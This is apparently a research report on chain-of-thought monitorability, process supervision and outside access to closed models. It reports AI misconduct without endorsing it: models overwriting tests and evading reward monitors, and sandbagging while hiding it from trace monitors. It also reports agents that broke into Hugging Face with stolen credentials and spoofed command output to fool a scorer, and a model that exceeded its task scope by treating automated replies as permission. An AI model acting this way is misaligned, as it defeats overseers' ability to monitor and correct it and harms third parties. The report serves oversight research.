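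*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) proposes similar additions to verifiable-reward training, which reward traces that a reader can check and that affect the answer. Such rewards can conflict with accuracy. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), weighting faithfulness and correctness equally improved faithfulness more slowly than rewarding faithfulness alone, while the correctness reward stagnated.

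Penalties for cheating can also work better than OpenAI's did. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong and Engels (2026) trained Qwen3-4B in a programming environment where it could overwrite the tests. The model sometimes learned to evade even very accurate monitors by exploiting systematic flaws in them. When monitors gave the model more information to learn from, they suppressed cheating more, but the model also evaded them more often. Adding easier problems could reduce cheating, perhaps because honest attempts then succeed more often.

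Wong and Engels used these findings to design monitors for two other tasks, medical conversations in which the model could earn reward by flattering the user and biographies in which it could invent facts. Some versions reduced the hacking rate to its level before training. These results are encouraging, but they come from a 4-billion-parameter model and environments where the researchers already knew what kind of cheating to look for.

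### The size of the experiments

Yan and Hewitt's settings allow a rough comparison with the reviewer's guess. If each training step used 16 questions with eight attempts each, and every attempt reached the 8,192-token limit, the 800-step coding runs would have generated 839 million tokens and the 120-step word-limit runs 126 million. The true totals are probably much lower because most attempts would finish early.

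| Training | Tokens |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking's run, reviewer's guess | 10 trillion |
| Attempts that the affected grader scored (1.5%) | 150 billion |
| Equivalent if the trace changed 1% of those scores | 1.5 billion |
| Equivalent if the trace changed 0.1% of those scores | 150 million |
| One of Yan and Hewitt's coding runs | At most 839 million |
| One of Yan and Hewitt's word-limit runs | At most 126 million |

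The reviewer argued that the accidental pressure, even scaled down, could exceed the training in almost all published research on how quickly monitorability declines. With the 1% figure, it would exceed both kinds of run in the table. With 0.1%, it would be roughly the size of a word-limit run, which was enough to produce a model that ignored the limit in every answer and rarely revealed this in its trace. So the corrected arithmetic weakens his argument but doesn't remove the concern.

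The comparison is loose in other ways. Yan and Hewitt's rewards never depended on the trace, so their runs don't show how fast a trace grader would change the trace. A model gets one reward per attempt, and attempts in a frontier run may be much longer than 8,192 tokens, so the same number of tokens may contain fewer rewards. The 1.5% may also apply to only part of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training, which would make all the estimates for that model too high.

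DeepSeek-R1 is a larger public example of training that rewards the written reasoning. DeepSeek did this deliberately, applying its harmlessness reward to the reasoning as well as the final answer. But it has not released a checkpoint from before it added that reward, so outsiders can't measure what the reward changed.

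## Do findings on open models hold for the most capable closed ones?

Researchers who study an open model in place of a closed one assume that the two behave alike. They can seldom check this because they would need the closed model's raw traces. OpenAI has published measurements of one property, controllability, in both kinds of model. Controllability is how well a model can change its trace when told to. It matters for process supervision because a model with enough control could write steps that a grader would rate highly and reach its answer some other way.

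### Instructions about the trace

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, describes a test called CoT-Control. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain keywords or add a given word to every sentence. A version for the bakery problem could forbid the word "rolls". A model's controllability is the share of its traces that follow the instruction. Testers need the raw trace because a summariser might drop a forbidden word or restore the capitals.

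All 13 models in the study did badly. OpenAI gives a range of 0.1% to 15.4% for frontier models that were "current" at the time. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a range of 0.1% for DeepSeek-R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both ranges may be right, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already a year old and OpenAI's range covers only current models.

The models understood the instructions. According to The Decoder, they scored between 37.8% and 69.3% when the instructions applied to their final output instead. GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR" but wrote it several times, noted the slip in its trace, and then wrote it four more times.

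In two families of open-weight models, larger models had more control over their reasoning traces, though the gains tapered off with size. Control fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell more than tenfold as a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model was trained on mathematics with verifiable rewards. That decline could be measured because Olmo's developer releases intermediate checkpoints. Telling models that someone was monitoring their traces raised control by up to four percentage points.

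OpenAI concluded that control was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at that point. It said it did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

### The jump to GPT-6 Astra

Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported these results for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Traces that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
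| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction. One instruction told the models to alternate between capital and lowercase letters while solving a physics problem. GPT-5.5 spent much of its trace discussing whether to obey, and GPT-5.6 Sol used symbols instead of prose. Astra wrote its whole derivation in alternating letters and got the right answer. Another instruction told the models to think about anything else while answering a trivia question. Astra answered correctly, but its trace described sunlight on a wooden desk and contained no steps for a PRM to score.

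The March and September figures are not directly comparable, because the March scores cover traces of any length across all tasks, while the September scores cover only question-answering tasks and a narrow range of lengths. OpenAI also reported 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but for traces of 10,000 characters, or very roughly 2,500 tokens. Longer traces are harder to control, so the figure would probably have been higher at 1,000 tokens.

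The three September scores are comparable with one another and rise 36-fold from GPT-5.5 to Astra. But matching by length may understate Astra's lead. Astra tends to write shorter traces than Sol, so the questions on which it writes 1,000 tokens are probably harder, and harder tasks tend to lower controllability.

Control fell during Olmo's reinforcement learning but rose during Astra's, so extrapolating from Olmo would have given the wrong direction. Extrapolating from OpenAI's own earlier models would have failed too, because OpenAI describes the rise over Astra's training as unlike what it saw in those models. Even full access to GPT-5.5 would not have been enough to predict it. The problem is therefore partly that it is hard to predict a new generation of models from an old one, whether or not the weights are public.

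The finding on size correctly suggested a rise in control, but the tapering gave little reason to expect a jump this large. OpenAI is still investigating the cause. It is fairly confident that no grader put significant direct pressure on the traces, and quite confident that changes in architecture don't explain the rise.

### How OpenAI scores monitorability

Controllability is only an indirect sign of how well a monitor will do. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared the two across 12 models, and the relationship depended on the type of instruction and on the monitoring test. (*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) used six of OpenAI's own tests for this.)

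In its December 2025 study, OpenAI measured monitorability directly. In each evaluation, a monitor answers a question about what the model did. The evaluations are of three types:

| Type | Set-up | What the monitor has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Researchers add something to the task, such as a hint, and compare behaviour with and without it | Whether the addition influenced the answer |
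| Process | The problem has only a few valid solution paths, which experts list in advance | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome property | A grader can reliably measure some property of the output, such as cheating on a test | Whether the output has that property |

Process evaluations are the closest to process supervision, but they test whether a step is visible in the trace, and a process reward model (PRM) also has to judge whether the step is right.

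The score combines the monitor's successes on both kinds of case:

*g-mean²* = (share of positive cases flagged) × (share of negative cases cleared).

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest attempts scores 0.72. One that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

Intervention evaluations need an adjustment because a model may have given the hinted answer anyway. If *p*<sub>0</sub> is the rate of that answer without the hint and *p*<sub>1</sub> the rate with it, the share of hinted answers that the hint must account for is at least

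*R* = (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / *p*<sub>1</sub>.

Suppose a hint raises the rate from 30% to 75%, so that *R* is 0.6. Under the rule in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), the monitor gets a full score if it flags at least 60% of the hinted answers, and half the score if it flags 30%. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that researchers generally cannot identify which individual answers the hint caused. A monitor could therefore flag the right number of answers but include some that the hint did not cause.

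OpenAI tracked monitorability through two of its large reinforcement-learning runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. Two runs are a small sample, and OpenAI did not rule out a decline at larger scales.

To study the effect of model size, OpenAI trained a series of models whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of 100. It found that a small model that reasons for longer can nearly match the capability of a larger model run at low effort, while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation and slight loss of capability a "monitorability tax". It trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model did not fit the trend.

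### What outsiders can run

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the datasets and the code for the score. They left out evaluations that rely on private or restricted data. Three others are available only in part:

- the mathematics process evaluation, limited to problems from AIME;
- Flaky Tools, limited to tasks from the CharXiv benchmark;
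- Impossible Coding Tasks, limited to tasks from LiveBench.

They also corrected a flaw in the intervention scores. For each problem, OpenAI samples the model 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it. If the intervention does nothing, chance makes it look effective about half the time. The corrected method uses 60% of the samples to decide whether a problem shows a real effect and the other 40% to score it.

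The correction removed an apparent finding from the original study, that monitorability on a sandbagging test fell late in reinforcement learning. Under the new method, too few problems showed a real effect after about step 600 for any score to be reliable. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so there was little for the monitor to detect. Other researchers who plot monitorability over training could easily make the same mistake.

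Outsiders have started using the method on open-weight models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the developer's own model with GLM-5.3-Flash, chosen partly because it exposes its full trace, and finds that the two match on the process tasks. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tracks the score in two models during training with verifiable rewards, using Qwen2.5-32B as its main monitor.

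OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to monitor Astra. Stronger models generally make better monitors, so a score from a Qwen monitor can't be compared directly with one from Sol. A university could pay to use Sol on an open model's traces, so that both scores came from the same monitor. But it would still depend on OpenAI for Astra's score, because only OpenAI can run Sol on Astra's traces.

### Fewer steps to read

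Astra's traces were less monitorable than Sol's at most lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter traces, which often omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs and are more often empty or nearly empty. The gap largely closed once the traces were longer in three environments, but remained in two others. In one of those two, a patient's opinion is added to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces looked independent of it.

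Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, though not always for reassuring reasons. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures. Sol hid them in acrostics and image metadata, while Astra usually put them in encoded comments, which were easier to spot.

The differences were larger when OpenAI instructed the models to hide something. It asked both models to answer questions about dangerous knowledge badly on purpose and to avoid detection. A monitor reading only the traces caught under 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes and nearly all of Sol's. When OpenAI asked Astra to be less monitorable in a coding test, its measured monitorability fell, while Sol's hardly changed. A model could therefore deliberately distort the measurement that is supposed to warn developers.

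These tests also suggest that access to raw traces is less useful than it would otherwise be, since a researcher with every trace GPT-6 Astra wrote would sometimes have nothing to label. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that the newer model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests.

### OpenAI's explanation

In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on 10 November, Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues looked for the causes. They used two indirect measures, controllability and how much a model can do without writing a trace, and studied four possible influences on them:

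| Influence | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | A base model with lower perplexity reasons better without a trace |
| Architecture | Some changes improve reasoning without a trace |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the trace |
| Training on model-generated data | Can increase control over the trace |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. With the loss from the section on distillation, summed over *T* tokens, it is

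*perplexity* = exp(*loss* / *T*).

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers try to lower perplexity in pretraining because doing so usually makes a model more capable. If lower perplexity also lets a model do more reasoning without writing it out, traces will contain less of that reasoning as models improve.

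OpenAI's statement in September was about control over the trace, so the finding on architecture doesn't contradict it. Architecture could still reduce monitorability by letting a model do more before it writes anything. OpenAI also noticed in September that the two abilities rose together.

OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors. OpenAI's prediction is plausible given how much Astra's scores changed in one generation, but it relies on closed models that nobody else can test in the same way.

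Parts of it can be tested on open models. Lower perplexity is not unique to OpenAI, and many open-weight developers train on text from other models. A group could measure perplexity across Olmo's pretraining checkpoints and see whether accuracy without a reasoning trace rises as perplexity falls. It could also train two copies of a model, one with model-generated data and one without, and run CoT-Control on both.

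### Computation that leaves no text

Just before Astra's release, news reports suggested that its architecture was a more direct reason for the missing steps. Fortune (2026) reported that part of the architecture uses "recurrent depth", also known as a looped Transformer. Tech Brew, citing The Information, explains that such a model repeatedly feeds its internal results back through itself and doesn't write out every intermediate step. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research warned that it could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

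A Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can build only on the results of the layers below it, which limits how many consecutive steps the model can compute before it produces a token. To compute a longer sequence, it has to write intermediate results as tokens and read them back. For this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps must pass through the trace at some point.

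Looping raises the limit on how many steps a model can take before it has to write. If a model has 100 layers and runs 20 of them five times, each token passes through the equivalent of 180 layers.

OpenAI has confirmed less than the press reported:

| Claim | Where it comes from | OpenAI's public position |
|---|---|---|
| Part of Astra uses recurrent depth | The Information, Fortune | Neither confirmed nor denied in Pachocki's statement below |
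| Astra's thinking takes place in a hidden layer | A fear among safety researchers | Denied |
| Astra writes out its reasoning less often | OpenAI | Confirmed, but not intentional |
| Astra's traces are less monitorable | OpenAI | Confirmed |

The denial appears in Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), where Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, blamed "confused reporting" and said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. According to the blog post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, this eases the worst fears.

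Pachocki's statement allows for some looping, since the model in the example above would stay within a factor of two of an unlooped one. If the statement is accurate, Astra still has to write out long reasoning, but outsiders can't verify the statement without knowing the architecture. Depth is also not the only factor, because a better-trained model can do more useful work with the same number of layers.

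A PRM scores only written text, so it can't score any of this computation, looped or not. Suppose a model works out internally how many rolls the bakery has left and writes only "28 × $2 = $56". The PRM gives that line a high score whether the model got 28 from 48 − 20 or from the two cancelling errors. With only one line to score, the PRM checks little more than the final answer, so process supervision turns into outcome supervision as the written steps disappear.

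Training a looped model on step scores would still change the weights inside the loop, but the reward couldn't distinguish a sound internal pass from an unsound one. To make that distinction, a grader would have to score the activations after each pass. Researchers can try this on open looped models, and *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* already measures how much information monitors get from such models' traces.

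### Other gaps between open and closed models

Scale is one reason to doubt that training results will transfer. The tenfold fall in control came from a model with 7 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning might first reduce control and then restore it in much longer runs, or the effect might depend on the base model. No open experiment has used a run nearly large enough to find out.

Open models also lag in capability. In Yeadon and colleagues' physics test, Claude Fable 5 was a much better checker than Llama 3.3 70B or DeepSeek V4 Flash. If monitorability depends on capability, today's open models may resemble an earlier generation of closed models. The CoT-Control results fit this idea, since GPT-5.5 scored as low as the open models and Astra scored higher. Running CoT-Control on each new open-weight model would show whether control jumps there too. If it does, researchers could study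 the change with full access, although the closed developers will probably have newer models by then.

OpenAI names model-generated data as one cause of greater control, but outsiders don't know how much of it went into Astra. They also can't easily measure how well Astra works without a reasoning trace, because OpenAI does not plan to offer customers the setting that turns reasoning off.

### Findings that carried over

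Several earlier findings do hold for Astra:

| Finding | Earlier evidence | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Longer traces are harder to control | Open and closed models in CoT-Control | Holds |
| Longer traces are easier to monitor | OpenAI's December 2025 study | Generally holds |
| Knowing about a monitor changes the trace | A rise in control of up to four points | Holds, with a larger effect |
| A hint can sway an answer while the trace gives other reasons | Resampling on a distilled Qwen model | Holds for patients' opinions |
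| Reinforcement learning reduces control | Olmo 3 7B | Reversed |

In the test in the third row, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system. A monitor that read only the traces caught every successful attack until OpenAI mentioned the monitor to Astra. Astra then wrote far fewer reasoning tokens, and some successful attacks at the highest effort had no trace.

The table suggests that findings about relationships within a trained model carry over to closed models better than predictions about what further training will do to a model. Five rows are too few to establish a rule, but they give some reason to trust a resampling result on an open model more than a training curve.

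For process supervision, the most important finding is that hard problems need written steps. Boppana and colleagues saw this in DeepSeek-R1, which formed its answers to difficult science questions only as the trace went on. OpenAI tested Astra on mathematics problems that take it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. OpenAI hid each problem inside a programming job and told Astra to put the answer in its code without a monitor noticing. Astra could solve the problems, but a monitor with access to its traces and actions detected the work every time. On mathematics of this difficulty, even Astra writes steps that a PRM could score.

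## What has deeper access given outside evaluators?

A few outside groups have had more access than the commercial interface provides. The most detailed public account of what they learned concerns an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI then let three investigators read about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw traces. Two of the investigators were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

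### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent attacks a piece of software through one specified flaw and brings back a "flag", data proving it got in. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve that way. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents with impossible tasks usually started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they shared a store of software packages and found they could leave messages there in the names of folders they created. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

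A log of the agents' actions would show most of this, but parts of the log would make little sense. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted it. They spent days on far more ambitious schemes instead of submitting it, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a second model would go through their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way, though OpenAI had set up no such check.

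The agents believed they were under a kind of process supervision, and many tried to falsify the record of their work. At least 20% showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Some developed a way to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found clear signs of this in 96 transcripts, all of them small tests.

| Question | What the record of actions shows | What the traces add |
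|---|---|---|
| Why attack Hugging Face? | Agents used stolen credentials and downloaded private data | They mainly hoped to learn how the scorer worked, and many were already sure that their own task was impossible |
| Did they know it was off limits? | They went ahead | They recognised that it was out of scope, and joined to help the other agents |
| Whom did they want to deceive? | They faked the output of some commands | Where they gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer, never people |
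| Did a recorded command really run? | A command that should print "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST" | The agent noted that its spoof had worked |

Agents also discussed the scorer in their messages, so the traces are not the only evidence for the first row. The traces matter more for the second row and for agents that did nothing. A reader in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* quotes a case in which an agent decided not to take part because it judged the activity malicious. In a log of actions, that agent would look the same as one that never noticed the attack.

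The traces could still leave things out, as the earlier experiments with hints showed. An agent that wrote only about the scorer may have had other reasons. The traces are more believable because METR saw little interest in disguising the reasoning, even though the agents expected a model to read their transcripts and went to great lengths to falsify their actions. METR isn't sure why, but one of its guesses is that OpenAI tries not to train on traces, so the agents had learned not to worry about who read them. If that is right, scoring the steps in training might have deprived the investigators of some of their best evidence.

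### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators had access to 1,300 transcripts but could not have read them all in the six days they had. Most were extremely long, often many millions of tokens. Even if each had only one million, a person reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need 50 hours for one transcript and 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, for all of them.

They therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, with about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Sol was an awkward choice because about 5% of the attacking agents were also instances of Sol. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose malicious code under a harmless-looking description, and Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no case of Sol lying but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

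This is the same problem that Yeadon and colleagues found with step checkers, on a much larger scale. Raw traces make it possible to judge each step, but someone still has to check the judge. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has released Transect, a tool for this purpose, which it describes as a way to follow an agent's work, decide what to investigate and check an interpretation against the transcript.

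The choice of transcripts also mattered. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 from a broader search for agents that had used the message board. If the review had ended after the planned two days, it would have relied on transcripts selected for signs of the intrusion, and the investigators couldn't have estimated how common the agents' behaviour was.

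OpenAI also set limits that no amount of reading could overcome:

- The investigators could not run the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident.
- How the behaviour arose in training was out of scope.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, beyond the scope and terms of the engagement.
- The public report could quote only 30 passages of raw reasoning. The private version had more than 100, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest.

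The last limit restricts process supervision the most. Thirty short quotations can illustrate a motive, but nobody could train or test a PRM on them, and other researchers can't relabel the transcripts to check whether they agree.

### Can an invited investigator be independent?

METR took no payment for the review, as is its policy. But it acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators after future incidents. METR says these considerations affected its judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its substantive claims.

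The commenter in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticizes OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wants investigators to have editorial independence and access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and wants legislation if companies won't agree. This criticism of the arrangement is fair, but it gives little reason to doubt the findings, since METR lists its restrictions in detail and says that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to its conclusions.

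METR has called for later investigations to go further and examine root causes, by establishing whether particular reinforcement-learning runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies address it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### The UK institute's tests of Astra

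AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. AISI gave the model security tasks in a simulation with no connection to real systems and watched whether the model attacked software outside the task's scope. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs and Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

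Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, and in some of these cases Astra noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A reader who saw only the actions might conclude that Astra had honestly tried to stay within its authority and had misunderstood the answer. A grader with the same limited view might even have rewarded the request for permission as a good step.

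Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* adds that Astra often recognised in its reasoning the limits of its task and then went beyond them. When AISI stated more plainly that anything unlisted was out of scope, the attacks became much rarer but didn't stop. AISI's main reservation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

Evaluators found Astra's reasoning harder to obtain and read than earlier models' reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports, citing OpenAI's system card, that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing in AISI's tests on long tasks. The UK's AI minister said the raw reasoning had also become more compressed.

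If 80% of summaries were missing at random, an evaluator would have a 20% chance of seeing a model's acknowledgement that it broke a rule, if the model made it only once. If the model acknowledged it at three separate points, the chance of seeing at least one acknowledgement would be 49%. Summaries probably don't go missing at random, so the real chance could be higher or lower. An evaluator also needs the raw trace to tell whether a summary is missing because the model wrote nothing or because the provider's software failed to summarise what it wrote.

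Even the raw trace may not include the reasoning evaluators need. In a July 2026 report, AISI examined models that cheated on its tests and found that they often wrote no reasoning about the cheating. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that counted as cheating, because it adjusts how much it writes before each step. AISI concluded that reading traces isn't enough on its own to detect cheating.

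According to *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, AISI also estimated that Astra, without a reasoning trace, solves half of mathematics tasks that take a person up to about 30 minutes, nearly eight times the figure for the next-best model. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reached a similar result in a separate estimate using 37 benchmarks. The forecasters who made this second estimate had expected models to reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade. On tasks within that range, a PRM may have few or no steps to score, however good the researcher's access.

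OpenAI accepts in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that auditors will need methods beyond reading the trace, and it is investigating one such method, monitoring activations. Relying on activations would make outside evaluators more dependent on deeper access, because they can read a trace as text but can obtain activations only from someone who runs the model.

### Rules about who may read the trace

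Developers sometimes share a model's reasoning but restrict which models may process it. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) tested whether monitors, with and without access to an agent's reasoning, could catch it secretly completing a side task. At OpenAI's request, METR used only OpenAI models to monitor GPT-5 when its reasoning was visible.

Such a rule is understandable, because another developer's monitor runs on that developer's servers, and using it would send OpenAI's traces to a competitor. But the rule makes the results harder to interpret. If GPT-5 proves easier to monitor than a rival's model, the cause may be its clearer reasoning or the particular monitors allowed to read its traces. To separate these causes, the evaluator needs to run every monitor on every agent's traces.

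The rule also prevents an evaluator from choosing the best available monitor. An evaluator who preferred Claude Fable 5, for example, could not use it on OpenAI's traces. And a developer's own models might share blind spots with the agent they are monitoring. One solution is to run an open-weight monitor on the developer's machines, so that no trace reaches a competitor, though it would probably be less accurate than the best closed models.

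### Proposals for grading access

Three proposals from 2026 use numbered levels or tiers, but they measure different things.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* defines levels of access by what an evaluator can do with a model and learn about it, and discusses how much time the evaluator needs. Brundage and colleagues define levels of confidence that an audit of the whole company can provide. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, define tiers by who may use a model, with broader access to less capable models.

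| Proposal | Lowest level | Middle | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Expanding External Access* | AL1: queries and minimal information | AL2: some internal values, such as token probabilities, and substantial information | AL3: activations, gradients, fine-tuning and comprehensive information |
| Brundage and colleagues | AAL-1: the best of current practice | AAL-2: more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word | AAL-3 and AAL-4: not yet feasible; at AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception |
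| Toh and Jain | Tier 1: limited models for learning, with open weights | Tier 2: research and development, with identity checks that tighten as capability rises | Tier 3: frontier models, for vetted organisations only and without public weights |

None of the three treats the raw trace as a separate level. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* includes it in black-box access only "sometimes", so two evaluators could both report black-box access even if one had every step of the reasoning and the other had none. A research group that wants to label steps would do better to ask specifically for raw traces than to ask for an access level. To train a model on step scores, it would need custom fine-tuning, which appears only at AL3.

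Outside evaluators can be as short of time as they are of access. AISI and the evaluation company Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. That is long enough to run a prepared test, but hardly long enough to investigate a strange result, then write and run a new test. The longest assessments in the taxonomy last more than 20 business days.

Toh and Jain are mostly concerned with misuse. They oppose publishing the weights of frontier models because a developer can't recall them or update their safeguards, and they cite an experiment that removed the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for under $200 of computing. This is a serious argument against releasing weights to everyone, but it doesn't apply to giving researchers access. Toh and Jain themselves require structured access for auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a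 system to find its weaknesses) in both of their upper tiers.

### What the EU code asks for

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories should give external evaluators "appropriate" access to the model, information about it and time to do the work. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* explains that the code does not specify what this means in practice. Appropriate access may follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative processes".

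The paper matches these three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but this is its own interpretation and the code doesn't bind anyone to it. Under this interpretation, a developer could meet the lowest standard with queries and minimal information. The paper suggests that this may be suitable for a minor update or a low-risk model, and that a model with a large jump in capability calls for AL2 or AL3.

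The code also briefly covers reasoning traces. Signatories write a report on each model for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Where relevant, the report should include information that bears on how well safety measures work, and the code gives the example of a chain of thought that has become less legible to humans. The drop in monitorability from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra looks like a clear case. But the code sets no standard measure, so two developers could report the same change in ways that can't be compared. A report to the AI Office also doesn't by itself give outside researchers anything to study.

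### Credits and fine-tuning services

Most researchers will never be part of an official evaluation. Their help usually comes from research programmes, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both run ones that give approved researchers free credits. The credits pay for queries through the ordinary interface, which makes collecting answers and summaries cheaper but doesn't reveal the trace.

Fine-tuning services let customers change a closed model without receiving its weights. The simplest kind only trains the model to imitate example answers, so customers can't use it to reward individual reasoning steps. OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini, introduced in 2025, came closer by letting customers supply the grader, but the grader scored the model's output, not its hidden reasoning.

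A customer could work around this by telling the model to write numbered steps in its answer and rewarding those steps. That would be process supervision of the visible solution, and it might mean users see fewer wrong steps. But the same training could also change the hidden trace, as in the experiments on output penalties, and the customer could not see how.

Fine-tuning services can also be misused. Toh and Jain cite researchers who used one to remove a closed model's safety training. They add that the provider can detect such an attack and revoke access, which isn't possible once weights are public. For research on mathematical reasoning, a developer could reduce the risk further by offering only a small model, checking who the researchers are and keeping the trained copy on its own servers.

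### Experiments on the developer's machines

A developer could also run experiments that outsiders design, and something like this happened during the Hugging Face review. The investigators' dataset contained only the 1.2 million entries, out of about 20 million, that looked like messages. They worked with an OpenAI researcher to examine the rest and confirm that nothing important was missing. The investigators chose the question and checked the result without taking the data away.

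The same approach could work for process supervision:

1. A university group writes a step grader and tests it on an open-weight model.
2. It sends the code to the developer, along with a plan that says which measurements it will publish.
3. The developer trains two copies of a small closed reasoning model, one with the step rewards and one with rewards for the final answer alone.
4. The group visits the developer, labels the steps in a random sample of raw traces from both copies, and leaves with the error rates but not the traces.

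The visit in the last step is meant to reduce the risk of theft. A useful study needn't involve many traces, but even a small leak could help a competitor, since s1 needed only 1,000 examples. If the group takes home only error rates, there is far less to steal.

Evaluators could also expose secrets in less obvious ways. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and that someone who reviews several companies may carry know-how from one to another. It recommends measures that other industries already use, such as non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts, logs of who opened which file, and rooms where visitors read documents under supervision. Technical methods could offer more protection. A secure enclave, for example, is protected hardware that can run an agreed analysis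 without exposing the model or the data. But these methods are still cumbersome, and current enclaves need all parties to be online at once.

Evaluators can also cause harm by accident. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent under test had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. AISI stopped the evaluation and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. In October, it published an update on how it had strengthened its security and what work remained. A developer could reasonably cite this incident when deciding who may run a frontier model with its safeguards off. The incident is much less relevant to a group that wants to read finished traces of algebra problems, since finished traces can't take actions.

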